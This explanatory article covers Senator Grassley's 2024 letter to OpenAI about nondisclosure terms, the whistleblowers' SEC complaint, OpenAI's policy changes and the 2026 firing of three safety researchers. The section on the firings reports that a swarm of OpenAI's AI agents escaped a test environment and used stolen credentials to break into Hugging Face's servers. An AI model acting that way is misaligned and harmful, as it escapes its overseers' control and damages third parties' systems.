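# Senator Grassley's 2024 letter to OpenAI on nondisclosure agreements and whistleblowers

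## OpenAI's employment agreements and the complaint to the SEC

On 1 August 2024 Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He wanted to know whether OpenAI's contracts with its staff kept them from reporting problems to federal regulators. Whistleblowers from the company had complained about those contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that enforces securities law, and Grassley had obtained a letter they sent to the agency's chair (Grassley, 2024). In May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would forbid retaliation against people who report certain AI dangers or violations of law.

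The disputed contract terms differ in ways that matter here, though people often call them all nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). Strictly speaking, an NDA forbids a person to reveal information the company treats as confidential. Technology companies routinely use NDAs to protect trade secrets, but a whistleblower's evidence of wrongdoing is usually confidential too. Read literally, an NDA forbids an employee to send a regulator an internal test report unless the contract makes an exception for regulators.

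A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticize the company, even if the criticism is true and relies only on public facts. A complaint to a regulator almost necessarily involves criticizing the company, so a clause with no exception for government agencies appears to cover it.

A severance agreement is a contract a company offers a departing employee. It usually gives the employee money or other benefits in exchange for promises and a release of legal claims. The promises often include an NDA and a non-disparagement clause, and the company can withhold the money from anyone who breaks them. A court might well refuse to enforce such a promise against someone who went to the authorities. But even an unenforceable clause can keep people quiet, because an ex-employee has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled, and perhaps before paying for a lawyer.

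### The exit terms exposed in May 2024

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, saw OpenAI's exit agreement and described it in May 2024, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog. The agreement forbade former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI, and even acknowledging that it existed violated it. Employees who declined to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned as pay, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

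OpenAI's terms were unusual because they put at risk vested equity, which departing workers had already earned as pay. Ordinary severance offers workers something extra in return for silence, and they can refuse it without losing anything they already have. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Business Insider repeated her remark and explained that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, because staff accept lower salaries in the hope that the shares will rise sharply.

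Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, faced this choice when he resigned two years later. He refused to sign the non-disparagement clause, with about $2 million in equity at stake, according to TIME. He remained free to criticize OpenAI, but confidentiality agreements still barred him from publishing its internal documents to support his criticism. It is hard to know how many of his colleagues faced the same choice and signed, because the agreement forbade them to mention it.

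Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published leaked company documents, including incorporation papers from April 2023 with Altman's signature, and questioned whether he could have been unaware. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that by 23 May OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the non-disparagement terms and had told them it had never canceled anyone's vested units. If that is true, Kokotajlo did not lose the $2 million he had risked.

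On 4 June a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms covering criticism about risk, and to stop using vested pay to deter such criticism. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and a culture in which staff could raise concerns openly. They asked for protection for people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

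William Saunders, a signatory who had worked at OpenAI for three years, attached the letter to his Senate testimony that September. The letter, in Saunders (2024), *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, includes an argument that has shaped the debate since: "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". Many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. If no law requires a company to test a model thoroughly before release, a company that rushes the tests breaks no law, and an employee who reports it may have no legal protection. Saunders also testified that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Reports of such weaknesses might also go unprotected, because the weaknesses are alarming but not obviously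 a crime by the company.

### The complaint and the letter to Gensler

The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC challenged OpenAI's contracts under an existing securities rule instead of waiting for a law about AI risk.

Their lawyer was Stephen Kohn, of the Washington firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, who has described his clients only as "one or more" current or former employees. Kohn (2024) writes in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that the firm first filed a formal complaint with the SEC, and that he then wrote to Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, on 1 July 2024 to press for quick action. The complaint asked the SEC to investigate the agreements and any misconduct they might have frightened employees out of disclosing. The Washington Post obtained the letter and reported on it and the complaint on 13 July. Grassley's office, which had received the letter from the whistleblowers,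 then shared copies with other news organizations, including the Associated Press, whose story ABC News published as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

The complaint is not public. Kohn's firm has said that the details must stay confidential to protect the investigation. Everything known about the complaint's contents comes from the letter and the firm's summaries, so outsiders cannot check the allegations against the documents that Kohn gave the SEC.

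The allegations covered more than the exit paperwork that Vox had exposed. In a line that the trade publication Legal Dive quotes, Kohn wrote that OpenAI had required staff to sign illegal contracts "to obtain employment, severance payments, and other financial consideration", so he was objecting to terms that people accepted when they joined as well as when they left. He called the agreements "prior NDAs". When Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) covered the letter, it was unclear whether any of them were still in effect.

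Kohn relied mainly on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed the year before. Keith Paul Bishop quotes the rule's central paragraph in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person*. The paragraph prohibits any person from acting to "impede" someone who wants to tell the SEC's staff directly about a possible breach of securities law. It gives one example of such an action, "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", and exempts certain information that arises from the legal representation of a client.

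The rule uses the verb "impede", so the SEC has to prove less than it would if the rule said "prevent". Legal Dive points out that in the agency's past cases, an agreement that discouraged people from contacting regulators was enough to break the rule, even if the company never acted against anyone. This matters a good deal for OpenAI, which defended itself on the equity point by saying it had never carried out the threat.

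Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four violations that the firm says it documented.

Kohn alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. An employee who suspected that OpenAI had misled its investors would reasonably conclude that the ban on criticism also covered a tip to the government. The SEC had already punished a similar omission. In 2023 it fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million for forbidding employees to share confidential information with third parties without making an exception for SEC whistleblowers. That case concerned confidentiality, while Kohn's first objection concerns disparagement, but the SEC's rule covers "any action" that impedes a report, so the difference probably does not help OpenAI much.

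**Prior consent.** Kohn also alleged that employees needed the company's permission before they could give confidential information to federal authorities. This may be the most damaging of the four for a nervous employee, because asking permission would tell the company who was making a report and what it concerned before the regulator heard anything. The company could also simply refuse. The SEC has objected to much milder terms. Its $35 million settlement with the games company Activision Blizzard in 2023 dealt with separation agreements that required departing employees to tell the company if a regulator contacted them, but not to get its approval.

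**Secrecy about the agreements.** The firm objected to confidentiality requirements "with respect to agreements that themselves contain securities violations". This most likely means that employees had to keep the contracts themselves secret, which fits Piper's account of an exit agreement that nobody could acknowledge. If a contract breaks Rule 21F-17, the contract is the evidence, and an employee who cannot show it to anyone cannot report it. Sophie Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* summarizes the objection slightly differently, as mandatory confidentiality about violations. Her summary deserves some weight because she was the law firm's press contact in 2024. On either reading, the term would keep a possible violation from the SEC's staff, which the rule forbids.

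**Waiver of awards.** Lastly, Kohn alleged that employees had to give up any money due to them as whistleblowers. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*, the SEC may pay a person whose original information leads to an enforcement action 10 to 30 percent of the monetary sanctions the government collects. On $10 million in sanctions, the award would be $1 million to $3 million. An employee who waives the award can still report, but someone who expects to lose a career, and perhaps equity, by reporting may be unable to afford to do so without it.

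The waiver was Kohn's strongest point, because the SEC had penalized a private company for one ten months earlier. Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company in Nebraska, had its departing employees waive whistleblower awards between February 2020 and March 2023. The SEC announced a $225,000 penalty under Rule 21F-17 (SEC, 2023). According to *Think Because You Are a Private Company* (2023), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the SEC imposed the penalty even though Monolith cooperated, only 22 agreements contained the waiver, and the contracts expressly preserved the right to file a charge with any government agency. The SEC had no evidence that Monolith had ever enforced the waiver, and nobody had failed to contact the agency because of it.

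The Monolith and Activision precedents are both settlements, and Monolith neither admitted nor denied the findings. They are good evidence of what the SEC will charge and what a company will pay to settle, but weaker evidence of how a judge would rule if a company fought the charges. Kohn's reading is also that of an advocate. His firm brought the case behind the SEC's first penalty for a restrictive NDA, $130,000 from the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root in 2015, and Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations* describes the firm as "the team behind Rule 21F-17".

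Kohn asked Gensler for an immediate investigation and four remedies:

- OpenAI should hand over every contract containing an NDA for inspection, which according to Law360 meant employment, severance and investor agreements alike.
- It should notify all past and current employees of the violations and of their right to report to the SEC.
- It should pay a fine for all the improper agreements.
- The SEC should direct it to correct the "culture of secrecy" its past actions had created.

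The notice to employees may well have mattered most in practice. Rewriting the template protects people who sign later, but someone who signed the old version and left in 2022 has no reason to know that anything has changed, and so keeps quiet. Kohn therefore insisted that the SEC make sure all prior agreements were "cured", even if the current ones complied. Monolith had sent its former employees such a notice, and the SEC took that into account when it set the penalty.

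### Why a securities regulator, and what it did

OpenAI's shares did not trade on any stock exchange in 2024, but a private company that raises money from investors is still selling securities, and it can defraud those investors much as a listed company can. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies that made private offerings of securities, according to the law firm Willkie. It has also applied the rule outside employment. In 2024 a JPMorgan unit agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality agreements with its clients. When the SEC announced the Monolith order, its Denver director, Jason Burt, said the duty fell on "both private and public companies". Wiley's lawyers thought the order showed that the SEC would also pursue private firms that were not directly buying or selling securities. Bishop doubts that a rule addressed to every "person" can reach everyone, but a company with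 OpenAI's investors is not a borderline case.

A more serious limit is that Rule 21F-17 protects only communication about possible securities violations. It would plausibly cover a tip that OpenAI had told investors its models were safer than it knew them to be, but probably not a tip that it had rushed its safety tests without misleading investors. Kohn tried to narrow this gap by citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he read as making every federal agency responsible for mitigating AI's risks. That gives the SEC a reason to act quickly, but it does not extend the rule's protection. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) noted that his firm also invoked other statutes, including the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

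The contracts could still break the rule, because a clause that bars all complaints also bars securities complaints. So the SEC could, in principle, force OpenAI to drop the clause for everyone and still leave safety whistleblowers as exposed to retaliation as the "Right to Warn" signatories had said they were.

The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* explains that only the agency may file an enforcement action under Rule 21F-17(a), so employees could not bring the case themselves. In July 2024, an SEC spokesperson told reporters that the agency "does not comment on the existence or nonexistence of a possible ...". The public therefore had Kohn's word as evidence that a formal complaint existed, and could not tell whether the agency was acting on it.

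The SEC was still enforcing the rule. WilmerHale's *SEC Continues Scrutiny of Provisions That Might Impede Whistleblowers* (2024) reported that the agency announced settled charges against seven companies on 9 September 2024. But all seven were public companies, and OpenAI was not among them. Grassley had already asked Altman how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023.

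## What Grassley's letter asked and what force it had

Before Grassley sent his public letter, his staff asked OpenAI's staff for records in conversations on 19 July and 29 July 2024, after the whistleblowers had given his office their letter to Gensler. Grassley's spokesperson told the Washington Post that they wanted documents on past and current employment agreements, and that OpenAI had not yet provided them when Grassley wrote to Altman. The Press Herald ran the Post's story as *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

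Grassley had already said in July that OpenAI's policies appeared to have "a chilling effect" on whistleblowers and that its NDAs "must change", as ABC News reported. He was more careful in the letter, writing that he was "concerned these agreements may be stifling" employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators (Grassley, 2024). A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law forbids an employer to punish.

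### Grassley's record on NDAs

Grassley told Altman that he had warned about restrictive NDAs for over a decade. In a footnote, he cited an April 2014 news release and two 2017 letters, one to Attorney General Jeff Sessions and one to the acting head of the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases. All three were about the federal government's own NDAs.

His main concern in that earlier work was the "anti-gag" provision, which requires federal agencies to state in their NDAs that staff keep their rights to communicate with Congress and to report misconduct to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. In a letter about FBI forms, Grassley (2013) said that the provision came from an amendment he introduced in 1988 and that Congress made it permanent law in 2012.

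Agencies often ignored the provision. In May 2013 Grassley's office asked all 15 executive departments whether they had put it into effect. Ten months later, well past his deadline, 11 had replied, ten of them incompletely, according to an article on the legal news site JD Supra. Grassley's office graded the departments, giving the Treasury the highest grade, a B+, and failing the four that had not answered. In March 2024, Grassley (2024) told inspectors general that agencies still left the wording out.

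The anti-gag provision does not cover private employers, so Grassley could not accuse OpenAI of breaking it. He based his legal objection to OpenAI's contracts on the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC.

### The rushed tests of GPT-4o

To show that OpenAI's staff had something worth reporting, Grassley cited the launch of GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI released in May 2024 to power ChatGPT. The Washington Post had reported on 12 July that some members of the company's safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the matter spoke to the paper anonymously, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had fitted the tests into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

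Grassley overstated this report when he wrote that it quoted "multiple employees" admitting that OpenAI had "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. Both words came from one person, a representative of the team that ran the tests. The representative acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" but thought a week was enough, and he denied cutting the tests short, saying, "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]". The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* also attributed "squeezed" to a single representative.

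The mistake is embarrassing, but it doesn't invalidate Grassley's point. The anonymous sources did describe a rush, and the representative called it "not the best way to do it". The representative also described precautions that Grassley left out. His team had rehearsed the tests in the weeks before the launch, and company leaders had agreed to release an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the results were alarming.

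A bigger weakness of the example is that the promise OpenAI had arguably broken, made to the White House in July 2023, was voluntary. A report about the hurried tests might therefore have fallen into the legal gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories had complained of, and OpenAI could not have closed that gap by rewriting its contracts. Grassley also said that Congress needed OpenAI's answers to oversee its "safety protocols and NDAs", but he asked nothing about how the company tested its models.

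### What the answers could prove

Grassley made three requests. He asked whether OpenAI had changed its employment, severance, non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements "to remove the restrictive provisions" and, if so, asked for copies of the updated versions.

Grassley did not list the provisions he meant, so a "yes" alone would have proved little. OpenAI could have dropped its ban on criticism, kept a clause requiring permission to speak to federal authorities, and still answered yes. The request for copies mattered much more, because with the new contracts Grassley's staff could have checked whether each of the four terms in Kohn's complaint was gone.

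But the new contracts would not have shown what employees had signed before. Grassley's staff had asked for past agreements in July, but he left them out of the written request. Without them, he could not use OpenAI's answer to check Kohn's description of the old wording. The new contracts also would not have shown whether OpenAI had told people who signed the old ones that they were now free to speak to regulators. Kohn had asked the SEC to order such a notice, but Grassley did not ask whether OpenAI had sent one.

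Grassley next asked how many requests OpenAI had received from employees since 2023 "to disclose information to federal authorities". He wanted all records of each request, including which agency was involved, what kind of information it covered and whether OpenAI had permitted the disclosure. He was trying to find out how the consent requirement alleged by Kohn had worked in practice.

A record of OpenAI refusing a single employee's request to talk to a federal agency would have been very damaging, and much stronger evidence than the SEC had needed against Monolith. Even a list of granted requests would have hurt the company somewhat, by showing that staff believed they had to ask.

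A count of zero would have been much harder to interpret. It could have meant that nobody at OpenAI wanted to report anything, or that people did want to but kept quiet after reading their contracts. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), Kohn said that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret laws if they reported violations to federal authorities. Employees may also have gone to the government without asking OpenAI, as Kohn's clients presumably did when they filed their complaint in June, which would have left no request in the company's files.

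The likeliest answer to Grassley's question about the number of requests was probably always zero, because a cautious employee would not tell an employer about a report against it. The question also covered only requests from "employees". Read literally, that leaves out former staff, who were bound by the exit agreements.

Finally, Grassley asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, and the basis and outcome of each. The SEC was not commenting, and OpenAI was the only other party likely to know whether there was an investigation. Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to his clients, but the paper could not determine whether the agency had opened one.

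The number alone would not have revealed much here either, since the SEC could have been investigating OpenAI for reasons unrelated to its contracts. The "basis" was more useful because, if OpenAI had named Rule 21F-17, the public would have learned that the agency was pursuing the complaint. An answer of "none" would not have cleared the contracts, because the complaint was at most two months old and the SEC might not yet have contacted the company about it.

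### Could Grassley compel an answer?

Grassley gave Altman two weeks to reply, until 15 August, but OpenAI would not have broken any law by missing the deadline or ignoring the letter.

Grassley signed the letter as ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee, the senior member of its minority party. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), ranking members cannot open an official committee investigation or issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. They may ask private persons to cooperate voluntarily, and Grassley's letter was such a request. He cited no legal power to demand the records and did not threaten a subpoena.

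Grassley could not get around this under the Budget Committee's own rules. Under the rules for 2023 and 2024, published in the Congressional Record as *Senate Committee on the Budget Rules of Procedure* (2023), members could vote on a subpoena by poll, but the chair, Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse, circulated the polling sheets. Any member could insist on a meeting instead.

Grassley had the right to propose a subpoena. In *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, the law professor David Rapallo (2026) points out that any committee member may move for one, even against the chair's wishes, and that the subpoena becomes binding if a majority agrees. Rapallo concedes that the odds are usually small, but such motions sometimes succeed. In 2025 Summer Lee, a Democrat in the Republican-controlled House, won a subcommittee vote to subpoena the Justice Department's file on Jeffrey Epstein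 although the chair opposed it.

Grassley would have faced another obstacle, because a committee may investigate only matters within its jurisdiction, and a private company's employment contracts seem to fall outside the Budget Committee's. If OpenAI had defied a subpoena, enforcing it would generally have required a vote of the full Senate.

Grassley's place in the minority only partly explains his letter's lack of force. Rapallo stresses that a letter from a committee chair is just as unenforceable until a subpoena follows. A chair's letter carries more weight because the recipient knows that a subpoena is more likely. But a Senate chair often cannot issue one alone. Grassley became chair of the Judiciary Committee in January 2025, and its rules required him to get the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote to issue a subpoena, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A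 Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026).

Companies often answer such letters anyway. Rapallo cites a House investigation of drug prices that obtained 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without a subpoena. But that was a two-year committee investigation, and Grassley, a minority senator with one letter, had much less leverage.

Grassley could not press OpenAI by holding up a Senate confirmation, as he had done with the Trump administration, because the company had no nominees for the Senate to confirm. In 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that individual members of Congress had no constitutional authority to conduct oversight. Grassley, then in his earlier period as Judiciary chair, protested to President Trump and placed a hold on the nominee to lead that office. He lifted it after the nominee conceded that members are authorized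 to seek information for oversight and the White House promised to respect requests from members of either party.

Grassley could put pressure on OpenAI, a private company, through publicity, the prospect of legislation, and information from whistleblowers. Two days before he wrote to Altman, he complained in a Senate speech, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), that the government "rarely provides information to Congress upon request", and said that what he had made public usually came from whistleblowers. If that was his experience with federal agencies, he probably didn't count on full disclosure from OpenAI.

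### The other letters to Altman

Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators, three Democrats and an independent, had already sent Altman twelve requests on 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024). Most were about safety and security, including whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research. The senators set a deadline of 13 August.

On contracts, the five senators mainly asked OpenAI to commit to not enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements and to removing any other terms it could use to penalize employees who raised concerns in public. Their example was the power to keep someone out of a tender offer, an organized sale in which staff can sell their shares to investors. This mattered because employees shut out of such a sale could keep all their vested shares and still have little chance of turning them into money. Grassley did not mention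 equity. The five senators did not ask for copies of the contracts or about disclosures to federal authorities.

On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats from Massachusetts, sent OpenAI a third letter, with answers due by 22 August. OpenAI had by then replied to Schatz's group, so they could ask for the evidence behind its statements. Warren and Trahan (2024) requested copies of the messages in which OpenAI said it had told current and former staff about the changes, which Grassley had not requested. They also asked how many reports the company's internal hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone had suffered for making one.

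Only Grassley asked whether employees had sought permission to go to the government and whether the SEC was investigating. None of the other letters had more legal force than his. OpenAI had said its employee handbook made clear that staff could report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan noticed a problem with this that Grassley had missed, and asked which document would govern if the handbook conflicted with an employee's signed contract.

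## What OpenAI answered and what it left unanswered

OpenAI responded to Grassley through the press on the day he wrote. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Washington Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". The Press Herald reported that she also said OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees in May 2024 and updated its documents accordingly. That same day, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had also voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, and said it had never used them.

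These statements answered only part of one of Grassley's three requests. Bourgeois confirmed that OpenAI had changed its agreements, but she mentioned only the non-disparagement terms, and Grassley's staff were still waiting for the documents. Neither Bourgeois nor Altman said publicly how many employees had asked for permission to talk to federal authorities, or whether the SEC was investigating. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, notes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC complaint led to any action.

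OpenAI had two more weeks to reply in writing. No written reply has turned up on Grassley's website or OpenAI's, though the company may have sent him one privately. If it did, the reply doesn't seem to have resolved his concerns. In mid-2025, Senator Grassley's office (2025) still described restrictive severance agreements and NDAs at "some AI companies" as a problem, without naming OpenAI.

### What voiding the non-disparagement terms changed

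On 31 July, the day before Grassley's letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had answered Schatz and the four other senators. According to NDTV (2024), Kwon promised that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current and former employees, except in specific cases where the agreement was mutual. In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticize the employee.

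This exception is hard to reconcile with Bourgeois's statement that OpenAI had voided the terms for "all" current and former employees. She may have left out a few negotiated agreements. But OpenAI did not say publicly how many people signed mutual agreements, or whether those agreements let them complain to a regulator. Departing employees usually have to bargain for mutual terms, so the people still bound may well be senior ones who know a lot.

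Kwon also promised less than Bourgeois did, because he promised only not to enforce the clause, and a company can do that while leaving it in the contract. The senators had asked for that promise, but the SEC had penalized Monolith over a waiver that the company never enforced.

Altman's assurance about equity also did not rule out excluding critics from tender offers, which the five senators had asked about.

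The biggest gap in OpenAI's statements was that they did not mention the consent requirement or the waiver of awards that Kohn had alleged. Voiding a ban on criticism does not change either term.

An engineer who left OpenAI in 2023 with a contract like the one Kohn described could have said publicly after May 2024 that the company was careless. But on paper, she would still have needed OpenAI's permission to give the SEC an internal test report, and would still have waived any whistleblower award.

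Hannah Wong, another OpenAI spokesperson, had said in July that the company had changed its "departure process". Her statement also left out the terms that Kohn said people had to accept when they joined.

### The Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI later published the whistleblower policy, which it calls the Raising Concerns Policy. In a version from October 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it did not prohibit anyone from reporting concerns or giving documents to the SEC, two federal labor agencies, or any other agency "charged with the enforcement of any laws". Bourgeois had described the policy to the Post in much the same way.

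The 2024 policy did not mention Congress, which writes laws but does not enforce them. It therefore would not have clearly covered the whistleblowers who gave Grassley's office their letter to the SEC.

The 2024 policy listed AI safety among the subjects that staff could raise, but only where someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy. OpenAI treated objections to product launches and research plans as disagreements about business decisions, and sent them to the teams responsible. The policy therefore gave little protection to an employee who thought a lawful launch was dangerous, a gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories had complained about.

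OpenAI closed much of this gap in a policy revised on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Staff may now raise any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. The policy's examples include "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes", which would probably cover the hurried tests of GPT-4o.

OpenAI also tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify the company first. It lists Congress, the SEC and the California attorney general among these authorities. This contradicts the consent requirement that Kohn alleged, and is OpenAI's clearest answer to the concern behind Grassley's second request. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, which had sent OpenAI's leadership detailed criticism of the 2024 policy, called the new one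 the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

OpenAI may not have acted entirely by choice. Its policy cites California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect that month. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* also notes that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act contain whistleblower protections.

The policy has limits that matter for the people Grassley was worried about:

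- It applies to employees, agents, interns and others who work for OpenAI. Former employees appear only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires companies to protect them.
- OpenAI does not say in it what happens to agreements that people have already signed. It does not mention whistleblower awards either.
- OpenAI lists taking documents out of its computer systems as theft, "unless protected by law". The 2024 version expressly allowed staff to give documents to agencies, but the new one has no such sentence, so a whistleblower with evidence has to judge what the law protects.

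OpenAI came closest to addressing existing contracts on the web page that introduces the policy, where it wrote that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures" (OpenAI, 2026). That position is reasonable and probably close to what the law requires. But a company can change its web page or its policy at any time, and neither obviously overrides a contract signed in 2022. Warren and Trahan's question about conflicting documents therefore remains open.

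### The firings of autumn 2026

Nine months after OpenAI revised the policy, it fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute that followed was mostly about what they had shared with outside safety researchers.

It grew out of a security failure that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

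OpenAI then gave two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. Korbak was its technical point of contact inside OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators wider access to the company.

The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each described on X what the company had told them.

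Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and gave him no details of what he had said or when.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denied doing so. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's reasoning closely enough to catch misbehavior.

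OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and the executive's messages stayed mixed in with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

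OpenAI defended the firings in a 9 October statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), saying that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that each of the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But it did not say publicly what information the three had mishandled.

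Free Press Journal later reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. The expert was Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their chats with him to delete automatically.

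If that is right, it helps explain why OpenAI was suspicious, but the setting doesn't prove that anyone sent anything secret, because many people who care about security use it. It may also have destroyed messages that could have cleared the three.

The two sides disagree most sharply about whether there were clear rules to break. OpenAI called its policies "clear". The three wrote that the company was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. They also wrote that they had acted within their roles, and that Balesni had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing materials.

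He did share some materials, so the question is who had the authority to decide what was safe to share. In the January policy, OpenAI lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct but does not say who can authorize a disclosure to a safety evaluator. The three urged the company to specify this.

Critics found the firings hard to reconcile with Altman's promise of wider access. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. The complaint is fair if the three people fired shared only what their jobs required, but many companies would also have fired them if they passed on model designs without permission. Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to know which happened.

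### Why the 2024 remedies did not fit

The whistleblowers of 2024 complained about contracts that could keep people from talking to the government, whereas the contacts alleged in 2026 were with private safety groups. Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that California law protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company. He said that sharing information with an outside safety organization was "not protected by any law that I'm aware of" and probably shouldn't be. Nolan (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* and agrees that the three fired employees probably wouldn't qualify as whistleblowers in law.

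Bullock wrote before the three had given their side. Balesni later said that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, which OpenAI denies. If he could show that the company had punished them for raising concerns internally, they would have a stronger case, and OpenAI would have broken its own policy.

In 2024 OpenAI could threaten the equity of departing employees, and it could remove that threat by rewriting a contract. Dismissals put pressure on the employees who remain, and no change to a severance agreement would help them. Wang thought her former colleagues would conclude that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

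Former employees now seem freer to criticize OpenAI. Kokotajlo had to risk his equity to keep his right to do so, while Korbak, Wang and Balesni criticized the company publicly within about a week of losing their jobs. What exit terms, if any, OpenAI offered them is unclear, but their openness fits the company's claim that it had dropped its old terms. They presumably remain bound by confidentiality, so they may be unable to publish the documents that would support their account.

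### The House letter

On 29 October Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firing of three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions, some about OpenAI's security incidents, and asked for answers by 13 November.

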